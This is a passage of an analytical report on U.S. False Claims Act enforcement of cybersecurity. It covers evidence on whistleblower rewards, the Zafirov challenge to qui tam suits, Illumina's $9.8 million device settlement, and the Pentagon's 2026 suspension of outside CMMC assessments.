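The best-known study of that decision is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, mainly from shareholder lawsuits, and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 percent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent.

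To see whether money mattered, they compared health care with other industries. Health-care companies bill the government heavily, so an employee who discovers a fraud there can often file a *qui tam* suit and collect a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. But health care differs from other industries in more than the availability of rewards. For example, a nurse or a billing clerk may find fraud easier to recognise than employees in other industries do.

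A reward might be necessary because whistleblowers risk their jobs. In 82 percent of the same study's cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, uses appeals-court rulings that changed how attractive it was to sue under the FCA in some parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. This is better evidence than the health-care comparison because the rulings changed the incentive without changing the industry.

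*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acted as employees who learned that their manager was breaking the law at the public's expense. Those who could earn a reward were significantly more likely to report it. The money did not substantially weaken their concern for what other people would think of them, although some critics had worried that payment would drive out better motives. Participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large a reward would have to be.

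None of these studies was about cybersecurity. The effects they found probably run in the same direction there, since a security manager weighs the same risks as a billing manager. The size of the effects may differ, because rewards in cybersecurity cases have been small compared with those in health-care fraud cases.

### The case against bounties

Critics say that rewards attract weak suits, because a relator whose lawyer works for a share of the winnings has little to lose. This complaint has become more common with the growth in data-mining suits. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that relators increasingly use AI to search the data, and that experts expect more companies to face allegations that may be false. Even a weak suit takes up investigators' time and costs the defendant money.

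The findings on appeals-court rulings answer this concern fairly well, at least for the period they cover, because higher rewards brought in suits that did better on average. Defendants also have some protection, since the Justice Department can have a suit dismissed over the relator's objection, and a court can make a relator who proceeded without the government pay the defendant's legal fees if the claim was clearly frivolous. Speculative suits are less likely in cybersecurity because outsiders cannot see the scores, but Adams, an outsider, kept his suit against Dell going for about seven years.

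A more serious worry is that relators can earn more by delaying. Suppose a contractor's missing controls cost the government $500,000 a year, the case settles for double that loss, and the relator receives 18 percent. An employee who sues after one year gets $180,000. If she waits until the end of the third year, she gets $540,000, and the government's information has been at risk for two more years.

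The first relator to file generally blocks anyone else from suing over the same facts, and this is the law's main deterrent to waiting for the damages to grow. A relator who waits may lose the whole reward to a colleague, and the two suits against Johnson Controls show that more than one person can bring a case against the same company. That risk is smaller when only one or two employees understand the problem.

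The known dates don't suggest that cybersecurity relators have delayed suing to get more money. Craig and Koza sued about eight months after Koza found the problem at Georgia Tech, and Berich sued MORSE less than six months after the consultant's report. The government took much longer to investigate than any of them took to sue, so quicker investigations would probably save more time than a rule against late reporting.

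Employers also object that a reward tempts employees to go to a lawyer instead of the compliance office, which could have fixed the problem in a week. The FCA does not require a relator to report internally first. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 relators from settled cases for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had, by their own account, first tried to fix the matter within the company. However, the sample would not have included people whose employers listened to them.

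The cybersecurity cases look similar. By their own accounts, Markus, Decker and Koza all raised the problem internally before going to the government.

Another reason the compliance objection fits cybersecurity poorly is that the relator often works in compliance. The SEC's reward programme makes it harder for compliance officers and auditors to receive awards, on the theory that finding problems is already their job. A similar rule under the FCA could have excluded people like Root and Vance, and few others at their companies would have understood what was wrong.

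In 2014, Britain's financial regulators advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, partly because they found no evidence that American rewards had increased the number or quality of reports. Later research on appeals-court rulings suggests otherwise. Current evidence favors rewards, though the fear of delay is reasonable given how the Act calculates the relator's share.

### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

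Some defendants have argued that Congress had no power to let private people bring these suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to take over the case. In February 2024 the defendants asked the judge to end it, arguing that *qui tam* suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers.

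They relied on three of its clauses. The Appointments Clause sets out how the government must choose its officers. The Vesting Clause gives the president executive power, and the Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed Zafirov's case in September 2024 under the Appointments Clause. Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer of the United States holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. Mizelle found that a relator does both. Nobody had appointed Zafirov as the Constitution requires, so she could not sue for the government. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes this as the only decision to strike down the *qui tam* provisions on constitutional grounds.

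On September 1, 2026, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit unanimously set the dismissal aside. The judges held that a relator does not have a continuing position. As King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026) explains, they looked at four features of the role:

- A relator works on a single case and has no duties left when it ends.
- A case may last for years, but that does not turn an occasional duty into a permanent one.
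- A relator receives one payment, and only if the case succeeds, whereas an officer draws regular pay.
- The role is personal, so no replacement relator takes over if the first one dies.

The panel compared a relator to the surgeon in an 1879 Supreme Court case, who examined pension applicants when the pension commissioner asked and earned a fee for each examination. It distinguished relators from the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a temporary prosecutor whom the Court had treated as an officer, because a successor could have taken over the counsel's work and a permanent public fund paid for it.

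This reasoning fits an employee who sues once over what she saw at work. It seems a little strained for a data-mining firm that files many suits, but the panel assessed the position one case at a time and would presumably treat the firm the same way.

Because that point was enough to decide the appeal, the panel did not consider whether relators exercise significant authority. The defendants had stressed that question at the hearing, where they called relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters". The panel also sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the trial court, which had not ruled on them.

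### The arguments still open

Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) points out that the Vesting and Take Care arguments do not depend on whether a relator is an officer. The defendants argue that choosing whom to sue for defrauding the government is an executive function. A relator makes that choice without asking the president, who cannot fire her and may not want the suit.

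Supporters answer that the government keeps substantial control. It can take over the case, settle it or have it dismissed, and in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can seek dismissal even after initially declining to join. Supporters also note that the first Congresses passed several laws allowing private people to sue and keep part of a penalty. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Court said that a relator sues partly as the owner of a share in the government's claim, which makes her look more like someone collecting a debt than a prosecutor. But the Court expressly left the Article II question open in that case.

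Justice Clarence Thomas took up that question in a dissent in *Polansky*, writing that there were "substantial arguments" against *qui tam* suits. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider them, and Kavanaugh and Thomas repeated the point in 2025. It takes four justices to accept a case and five to decide one. In May 2026 the Court declined to review *Streck v. Eli Lilly*, in which it could have addressed the issue, but that denial is not a ruling on whether the suits are constitutional.

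Two appeals courts are considering the question. In the Third Circuit, the drug company Janssen is appealing a verdict for relators who accused it of paying kickbacks and promoting HIV drugs for unapproved uses. The judges heard *Penelow v. Janssen Products* in March 2026 and then sent it to a mediator, so the parties may settle before the court rules.

*Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, in the Fifth Circuit, may be the more dangerous case for relators. A medical practice is challenging a jury's finding that it billed Medicare fraudulently. The full Fifth Circuit upheld *qui tam* suits in 2001, and a panel has to follow that decision, but two of the court's judges have recently expressed doubts about it. The practice has asked the full court to hear the case if the panel decides it is bound. The Justice Department has joined the appeal to defend the law, as it did in *Zafirov*.

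Defendants are still far from getting these suits declared unconstitutional. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had rejected Article II challenges before the Eleventh rejected one of them, and Mizelle's ruling no longer stands. The Sixth Circuit recently refused to hear an early appeal on the issue, citing its 1994 decision. The most likely threat to relators is a Supreme Court case a few years from now.

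### What cybersecurity enforcement would lose

Whistleblowers started the cases against Aerojet, Penn State, Georgia Tech, MORSE, Raytheon, Honeywell, ILC and Johnson Controls, which brought in about $44.2 million. Verizon and Aero Turbine reported themselves and DIBCAC assessed LOGZONE, and those three settlements brought in $6.3 million. Cases started by whistleblowers therefore produced seven-eighths of the money. If Hill belongs in the comparison, that share falls to about two-thirds, because the Justice Department's announcement of that settlement mentioned no whistleblower.

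A court could rule against relators narrowly or broadly. If it barred only suits that the government has declined to join, like *Zafirov*, the direct loss would be small, since only Aerojet's of the eight cases went ahead without the government. But the option of proceeding alone matters in other cases too, because it gives a relator's lawyers a reason to take a case that the Justice Department might not have time for.

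A ruling that private people may not file such suits at all would do far more damage. It could also affect suits under seal, such as those Bracker's firm still had in late 2025. Unless the government filed those claims itself, the public might never learn the contractors' names.

Insiders could still tip off the Justice Department, and their protection against retaliation would probably survive, because it covers an employee's own losses. Congress could also pay for tips, as it does through the SEC, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in its larger cases. These informants do not sue on the government's behalf, so the Article II objection would mostly disappear.

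But an agency can leave a tip unread. When a relator files a complaint, a lawyer has already tested the evidence, and a judge expects the government to say eventually whether it will take the case. Even with that pressure on the department, Tenney waited more than four years.

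## Illumina: liability for a product's security without a proven breach

Most of the contractors discussed so far allegedly failed to protect information on their own networks. Illumina, a San Diego company that makes machines for reading DNA, allegedly sold the government insecure machines. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million over sales to thirteen federal departments and agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The buyers included the Army, the Smithsonian Institution and the Justice Department.

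Cisco had settled over insecure cameras six years earlier, also without evidence of a breach. The government objected to Illumina's process as well as its product, contending that the company had no adequate way to find and fix security flaws, either while designing the machines or after selling them. In *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk*, Dunn, Florence and colleagues (2025) describe the Illumina settlement as apparently the first cybersecurity settlement under the FCA with a medical device manufacturer.

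### The flaws in the software

The settlement covered ten machine models that ran one or both of two Illumina programs. Local Run Manager controls sequencing runs and analyses the data, and Universal Copy Service copies the results to a cloud folder.

CISA (2022), the federal cybersecurity agency, warned the public about Local Run Manager on June 2, 2022. Its advisory, *Illumina Local Run Manager (Update A)* (2022), described five flaws and rated three of them 10 out of 10 for severity. The program ran with more control over the machine than it needed, and by default it did not check who was using it. Anyone who could reach the machine over a network could therefore upload and run software, change settings or read data. Versions up to 2.4 also sent data, including login details, without encryption.

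Illumina told customers about a similar problem in the second program in April 2023. CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service* lists one flaw rated 10 and another, rated 7.4, that again came from unnecessary privileges. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023) that an attacker could make diagnostic machines give altered results or none. CISA knew of no public exploits for the flaws in either program, and the FDA had received no reports of an attack through the second program.

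### What the whistleblower alleged about the company's process

Erica Lenore joined Illumina in May 2020 and became a director responsible for products already on the market. She filed a *qui tam* suit in September 2023, a year after the company dismissed her, but no court ruled on whether her account was true.

Lenore's complaint traces the Local Run Manager problem to an attempt to please customers. By 2019 the software was locking some users out, and Illumina allegedly responded by disabling a safeguard that limited what each user could do. In April 2020 the company's own risk analysis found that users could change where a machine stored patient data, but concluded that lab scientists would not do this maliciously.

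A team that Lenore led in July 2020 learned that Illumina had never run a penetration test (an attempt by testers to break in) on any of its products. The team also found an inbox for security complaints that nobody checked. One unread message was a warning from the Department of Homeland Security about flaws in Illumina's products. The company created a product security team in October 2021, with a director and a skeleton staff. That month Roche, a large customer, reported flaws in Local Run Manager that it had found in its own penetration test.

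CISA's advisories partly support her account. CISA credits an outside testing firm with reporting the first set of flaws, and ten months later the second program had the same kind of excessive privileges. But Illumina itself reported the second set to CISA, so by 2023 it apparently had some way to find them.

Lenore said that when the head of product security reported more critical flaws in August 2022, two executives cancelled the meeting she had called to investigate because they wanted to keep the matter within research and development. She went to the compliance department, whose staff assured her she would not face retaliation. On September 1, Illumina dismissed her by video call, citing a restructuring.

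Lenore's share of the settlement was $1.9 million, or 19.4 percent, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. She settled her retaliation claim separately. She was not a security specialist, but she had led the recall of Local Run Manager, which affected about 16,000 machines.

### What made the invoices false

In the settlement agreement, the government contended that Illumina's claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Its stated reason was that the two programs had vulnerabilities and Illumina lacked an adequate product security programme and sufficient quality systems to identify and address them.

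The government made four more specific allegations:

- Illumina knowingly left security out of the design, development, installation and monitoring of its software.
- It gave too little support to the people and systems responsible for product security.
- It did not adequately correct the design features that caused the vulnerabilities.
- It falsely claimed that the two programs adhered to security standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST.

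Liability without a proven breach is the easiest part to defend, because an invoice is true or false when the company submits it. Whether a hacker attacks later is mostly luck. Lenore alleged that ransomware had hit Illumina machines at two universities, in 2016 and 2018, but the government did not rely on those attacks, so it avoided having to prove what caused them.

The falsehood is harder to identify. Only the last of the four allegations concerns a statement. Poor design and an understaffed security team don't make an invoice false unless the company promised something better. The agreement doesn't identify any contract term that required a product security programme, and it doesn't specify which ISO and NIST standards Illumina claimed to meet or where it made the claim.

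One of Illumina's certificates shows how such a claim could mislead. In 2023 the certification firm Schellman certified that Illumina's security management met ISO 27001, a widely used standard for running a security programme. The certificate covered only eight named platforms, which did not include Local Run Manager or Universal Copy Service. A salesperson could truthfully call Illumina certified, and a buyer could wrongly assume the certificate covered the software on the machine. Georgia Tech's campus score allegedly misled the Pentagon in much the same way. The agreement does not connect the government's allegation to this certificate.

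Lawyers have also disagreed about where Illumina's duty came from. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement with Medical Device Company for Cybersecurity Violations* (2025) describes the case as based on FDA quality standards. Lenore's complaint did rely on those standards, which require manufacturers to validate their designs and correct problems. But Dunn and colleagues point out that the government did not cite any FDA requirement as the reason the claims were false, although they think the government implicitly accepted her argument.

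The government may have had a tactical reason for leaving the FDA out. Lenore sued in Rhode Island, part of the First Circuit, where judges had already counted the FDA's inaction against a relator in a medical device case. The settlement also covered only machines that agencies bought, although Lenore had alleged that private laboratories billed Medicare for tests run on insecure machines.

### How specific a security claim has to be

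A securities case offers some guidance on when a statement about security is specific enough to be false. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief for misleading investors. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases that advertised the company's "commitment to high security standards" (Cleary Gottlieb, *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO*). He considered such marketing "corporate puffery" (Morrison Foerster, *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*).

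Engelmayer let the case continue over a more detailed security statement, in which SolarWinds claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, to use a secure development process, and to have adequate network monitoring, password rules and access controls. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that he analysed only the passwords and access controls, so his opinion is less helpful on claims about NIST. He was also ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

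Lenore's complaint relied partly on Illumina's statement that it "is committed to data security". Engelmayer would probably have called that puffery too. Lenore had a much better example in the NovaSeq 6000Dx, a newer machine, because it involved a specific factual claim. Illumina had allegedly assured the government that it ran penetration tests, but had only scanned the machine's code. That machine was not among the ten models in the settlement.

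| Claim by the seller | What would show it was false | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to data security" | Almost nothing | A court would probably treat it as sales talk |
| "We follow the NIST framework" | Records showing that the company skipped whole parts of it | The framework is a guide with no pass mark |
| "We ran a penetration test before release" | Evidence that no test took place | The buyer may not have cared |
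| "This product is free from defects" | Any defect | Buyers know that software has defects |

The last claim resembles the warranty in the suit against Dell, which Judge Hogan dismissed partly for lack of materiality. The government would struggle to prove that a vague claim was false or that a sweeping one was material. Its best case would concern a narrow claim about something the buyer had asked for. An AI developer's report of a particular test might be such a claim.

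Calling a security programme "adequate" is closer to an opinion. Courts have mostly considered opinions under the FCA in cases about medical judgement. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a doctor's certification that a patient was terminally ill is not false just because another doctor reasonably disagrees. In 2020, the Third and Ninth Circuits declined to require an objective falsehood. A security chief who called the programme adequate after studying the test results would have a reasonable defence in the Eleventh Circuit, but one who did so knowing that nobody had tested anything would risk liability in all three circuits.

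A seller can also avoid the problem by making no claims. Hogan dismissed one of Adams's theories against Dell because Adams had not identified any statement by the company. The proposed new complaint didn't identify one either, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Whistleblower Unable to Revive Hardware Vulnerability Suit* (2022). After the Illumina settlement, National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025) warned that claims about ISO and NIST standards could become central to an FCA case. A cautious manufacturer might respond by deleting those claims from its brochures without changing the software.

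Government buyers could prevent this by requiring security testing in their contracts. If a contract requires an outside penetration test and a written report before delivery, a seller that skips the test has to admit it or make a specific false claim to get paid.

### What the government lost when the machines worked

The government did not allege that Illumina's machines misread anyone's DNA. Lenore argued that the government had not received what it paid for, the same approach to damages the Justice Department had taken in the Aerojet case. Suppose an agency paid $100,000 for a machine it believed was secure, and a buyer who knew about the flaws would have paid $96,000. The agency would have lost $4,000 when it bought the machine, even if nobody ever attacked it.

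The loss could also be the cost of making the machines safe, including staff time to isolate them from other networks, check them for intruders and install a patch. Illumina could have replied that it supplied the patches and that the patched machines were worth their full price. That reply is weaker for the years before the patches existed, when the agencies bore a risk they had not agreed to.

The parties set the restitution at $4.3 million without explaining how. The agreement does not give the agencies' total spending on the ten models, so outsiders cannot tell what discount this represents. Lenore's complaint put direct federal funding of Illumina at $43 million or more in 2022 alone, though that figure included grants and other products. The restitution was probably far less than the full refund that treating the machines as worthless would imply.

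Illumina paid almost 2.3 times the restitution, more than the usual double damages. It had reported both sets of flaws to CISA, but the agreement does not mention any credit for disclosure or cooperation. Reporting a flaw to a safety agency is different from telling the Justice Department that past invoices may have been false, which Aero Turbine had done. Aero Turbine received a discount in a settlement the department announced the same day.

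### Defences that no court considered

Illumina told investors that it denied the allegations and had settled "to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation". A spokesperson said the company had fixed the software problems for customers between 2022 and 2024, according to The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*. Illumina's revenue that quarter was $1.06 billion, so the $9.8 million settlement was less than one day's revenue. A company might well pay that much to end a case it expected to win.

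Illumina had a fairly good argument on materiality. The disputed sales continued until September 2023, more than fifteen months after CISA publicly warned about Local Run Manager. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which was one of the buyers. Under *Escobar*, Illumina could have argued that the flaws mattered little to the agencies because they kept buying the machines.

The government could have answered that the warning disclosed particular flaws and a patch, but not Illumina's alleged lack of a proper system for catching future flaws. This may be why the government put so much emphasis on the security programme. Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025) describes that focus as unique.

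The evidence of knowledge was also weaker for the earlier sales. Lenore described a meeting in April 2022 at which the head of product security told senior managers, including the chief operating officer, that the products were not "Secure-by-Design". That would have been strong evidence for sales after the meeting. But the disputed sales began in 2016, more than four years before Lenore joined the company, and her complaint contains much less about what managers knew at that time.

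The government would also have had to connect that knowledge to the people who made claims about ISO and NIST. In the Dell case, Hogan applied a rule that a plaintiff cannot prove a company's knowledge by adding together what different employees knew. That rule comes from the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and would not have bound the judge in Rhode Island.

The settlement sets no precedent on any of these questions. Another manufacturer could raise the same defences, and a judge would not have to defer to the government's position in the Illumina agreement.

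## Where the government added outside checks, and where it dropped attestation

The FCA already covered false promises about cybersecurity when the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. CMMC would send outside assessors to many contractors that had until then vouched for their own security, which suggests the Pentagon did not trust the threat of fraud suits alone to keep contractors honest. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a general condition of winning contracts. The White House had already dropped a separate attestation for software suppliers in January 2026.

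### How often contractors fell short

At the request of the Secretary of Defense, the DoD Office of Inspector General examined contractors' networks for its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contract involved no protected information, or the information was kept on government systems. They assessed the other nine and returned to a tenth company to see whether it had fixed weaknesses from an earlier audit.

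All nine had deficiencies. The problems included missing multi-factor login, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and poorly protected removable media. In one case, classified information spilled onto a commercial cloud service and a webmail server and stayed there for almost two years.

The sample of nine was nonstatistical, so the result can't be projected onto the other 12,000 companies. If the auditors had drawn the nine at random, the result would be strong evidence that no more than about 28 percent of contractors were fully compliant, because at that rate nine failures in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. The count also treats a contractor that missed one control the same as one that missed fifty.

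The auditors and the department partly disagreed about what contractors had to do. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters, and accounts that locked after 15 minutes idle or three failed logins. The chief information officer's deputy replied that federal rules on this kind of information prohibited these requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General still listed the password recommendation as open in 2025. A contractor's passwords might have met NIST's standard but not the auditors'.

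The auditors' findings about the government's contracting offices are harder to dispute. The offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved protected information. The auditors recommended that officials check contractors' compliance before the award and at least once a year afterwards.

A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), found that all ten academic and research contractors it examined had violated the NIST standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The audit warned that such problems could remain undetected because the department had no framework for assessing contractors under existing contracts.

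Neither audit compared a contractor's network with a posted score. The first came before the scoring method existed, and the rule requiring scores did not apply to the contracts in the second. The audits therefore measured how often contractors broke the security clause, not how often they lied about it, since some violators may have believed they complied.

Whether a mistake was honest or concealed matters a great deal in a fraud suit, but a hacker can exploit either kind just as easily. An outside assessor can also catch the honest and careless errors that the FCA does not reach, so outside assessment would still be useful even if the statute worked perfectly against fraud.

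Comparing contractors' posted scores with DIBCAC's scores for the same networks would give better evidence. LOGZONE posted 110 and got -170 from DIBCAC, but prosecutors had strong reason to choose a case with a large gap. The Pentagon could make the comparison itself, since its assessors and contractors record their scores in the same database. A random sample of contractors would show more about the accuracy of self-assessment than all the settlements combined.

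### What CMMC was meant to add

According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the scheme was meant to verify that contractors had implemented the required security measures, and it added no new controls for most companies. It sorted contractors by the sensitivity of the information they handled, and the department would rely less on a contractor's word as that sensitivity increased.

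| Level | What the contractor handles | Who assesses it in the 2024 design | Who assesses it during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive protected information | The contractor, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
| 2, certified | More sensitive protected information | An accredited outside firm, generally every three years | The contractor |
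| 3 | Information on high-priority programmes | DIBCAC, after an outside firm has certified Level 2 | The contractor, at Level 2 |

Level 1 covers only 15 basic requirements, as JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here* explains, while Level 2 covers the full NIST SP 800-171 catalogue. *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that the Defense Department expected the vast majority of Level 2 contractors to need an outside assessment eventually.

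The outside firm would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. MORSE's consultant may have done similar work, but it reported only to MORSE. Under CMMC the Pentagon would also receive the result, so a company that learned it had failed could not leave its old score in place for eleven months, as MORSE did.

The scheme also requires a senior company official to affirm, after each assessment and every year afterward, that the company has implemented the applicable requirements and will maintain them. The official enters this affirmation in the Pentagon's database, whether the company assessed itself or has an outside certificate.

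The affirmation gives prosecutors a dated statement from a named company official. This makes it harder for a company to dispute what it told the government, as Aerojet did, or to argue that its invoices never certified compliance, as Georgia Tech did. The company also can't easily rely on an old score, because the official must repeat the statement every twelve months.

A signature doesn't prove that the signatory knew the truth, since a chief executive may sign on the word of a security manager who is wrong or lying. But the affirmation's most useful effect may be to make signatories ask for evidence first. They have a personal reason to ask, and under *SuperValu* a court would want to know what they had seen.

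CMMC also gave contractors more to lose by answering honestly. Under the older award rule, the hypothetical machine shop with a true score of 98 could post that score and still win its Navy contract. At Level 2, a contractor can postpone only a limited set of controls, broadly those worth one point, and has to finish them within 180 days. Only one of the shop's four gaps, the recycled usernames, would qualify. The shop would have to fix its USB, login and encryption problems before it could hold a covered contract.

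A shop that falsely claimed to have fixed them would now gain a contract, so it would have more reason to lie. The lie would also be easier to punish, because the shop's lawyers could no longer argue that the award rule set no minimum. The false answer would have decided whether the shop was eligible, which is about the strongest evidence of materiality possible, unless officials knew the truth and paid anyway.

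The Pentagon's 2019 decision to create CMMC is weaker evidence against relying on fraud liability than it looks, because the FCA had hardly been enforced over cybersecurity by then. It had produced one cybersecurity payout, from Cisco, and the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative did not begin until two years later.

The later decisions are more informative. By the time the Department of Defense (2025) wrote CMMC into its contracting rules that September, the Justice Department had settled with Aerojet, Verizon, Penn State, MORSE and Raytheon, among others. The Pentagon still thought it needed the assessors. It may have kept them partly because departments rarely abandon a programme after six years of rulemaking, but it at least did not treat the settlements as a reason to stop.

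### Why the Pentagon suspended the assessors

The first phase of CMMC began on November 10, 2025, and let contractors meet the new requirements by assessing themselves. The second phase, due a year later, would have added assessments by the outside firms. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended the second phase and kept the self-assessments.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave cost and a shortage of assessors as the main reasons. Citing the Small Business Administration (SBA), she said that later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. She also told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and only about 100 assessors could provide one, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

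There was a real shortage of assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. If 100,000 companies each needed a new certificate every three years, each assessor, working alone, would have to complete about 53 assessments a year. Large contractors had also added unnecessary demand by requiring Level 2 from suppliers that did not handle protected information. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had warned that the Pentagon had not shown the workforce could meet demand, and that using waivers to cover the shortage would undermine the programme.

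The cost argument is less convincing. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment and affirmation, including roughly $31,000 for the assessors. The trade publication MeriTalk reports much higher estimates from the SBA, $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By the SBA's numbers, dropping the outside assessor saves only about a third of the cost.

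The two estimates probably differ mostly because they include different costs. The Pentagon left out the cost of putting the controls in place because it assumed companies already had them, as their contracts had required since the end of 2017. Buying new systems and hiring security staff costs much more than an inspection. For an established contractor, a large bill for "CMMC compliance" is partly for work it had been promising for years. Newcomers to defence work had made no such promise.

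The complaints about cost are therefore some of the better evidence that self-attestation had not worked. If most small suppliers had really met the standard, an outside assessment would have been a minor burden, costing perhaps $100,000. Ramish and Prince (2026) write in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that many small and nontraditional suppliers still appear far from full compliance, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

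The Pentagon asked industry for comments and said it would use them to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). Davies said that more than half of the 1,100-plus responses supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That support was to be expected, because many of the responses came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments.

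The details of the responses gave the Pentagon's case less support. *CMMC Pause*, an article by the security vendor Hive Systems, describes a Federal News Network investigation into internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over which information needed protection. Some objected to the assessors' fees, but suspending the assessors does not address the other complaints.

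Davies also argued that an assessment describes a network on a single day, and said she wanted something more continuous. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it applies at least as well to the three-year self-assessment that the department kept.

*CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (George Mason University, 2026) objects that self-assessments are no substitute for independent checks. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in the programme because it accredits the assessors, defended it while supporting changes to cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The assessors asked how the government would now prove that contractors were following its policies, and Davies acknowledged that the department still had to resolve this.

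In the meantime the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments, a limited number of government assessments and the FCA. Contractors must still post scores and make yearly affirmations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that enforcement risk remains, and Ramish and Prince think the risk may grow because a company can lose its eligibility for not affirming. Lawyers who advise contractors have some interest in emphasising this danger, but their reasoning is sound. The affirmation was designed to accompany an outside assessment, and for many companies it is now the main assurance the government gets.

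A September 3 procurement order made the suspension binding on contracting officers, who must remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts. The review was due to end on September 11. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force set out several short- and medium-term steps in late October. The Hive Systems article says these included a narrower restart of the second phase, which nobody had approved. According to the compliance vendor Agency, the suspension was still in force on November 2. The outside assessments had been due to begin on November 10.

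The department went back to relying on liability because it could not supply enough assessors and did not want to lose suppliers. None of its main reasons was that self-assessments had proved accurate, or that fraud suits had made them so. The decision was reasonable for a buyer in a hurry, but it is very little evidence about whether liability is enough.

### The software form

The government went further with software suppliers, dropping the common attestation too. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use covered software only if the producer attested that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. CISA released a common form in March 2024, which the producer's chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign. The form covered specific practices, such as separating the systems used to build software and checking the code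 for vulnerabilities. A producer could instead submit an accredited outside assessment.

In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered a central check of the attestation forms. Software producers would have sent CISA their forms with supporting evidence. CISA would have checked that the forms were complete and tested a sample against the evidence. The order also encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General for possible enforcement.

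President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before the system was running. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement. The office called the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security. It also objected that a single form discouraged agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks, and that the policy neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form.

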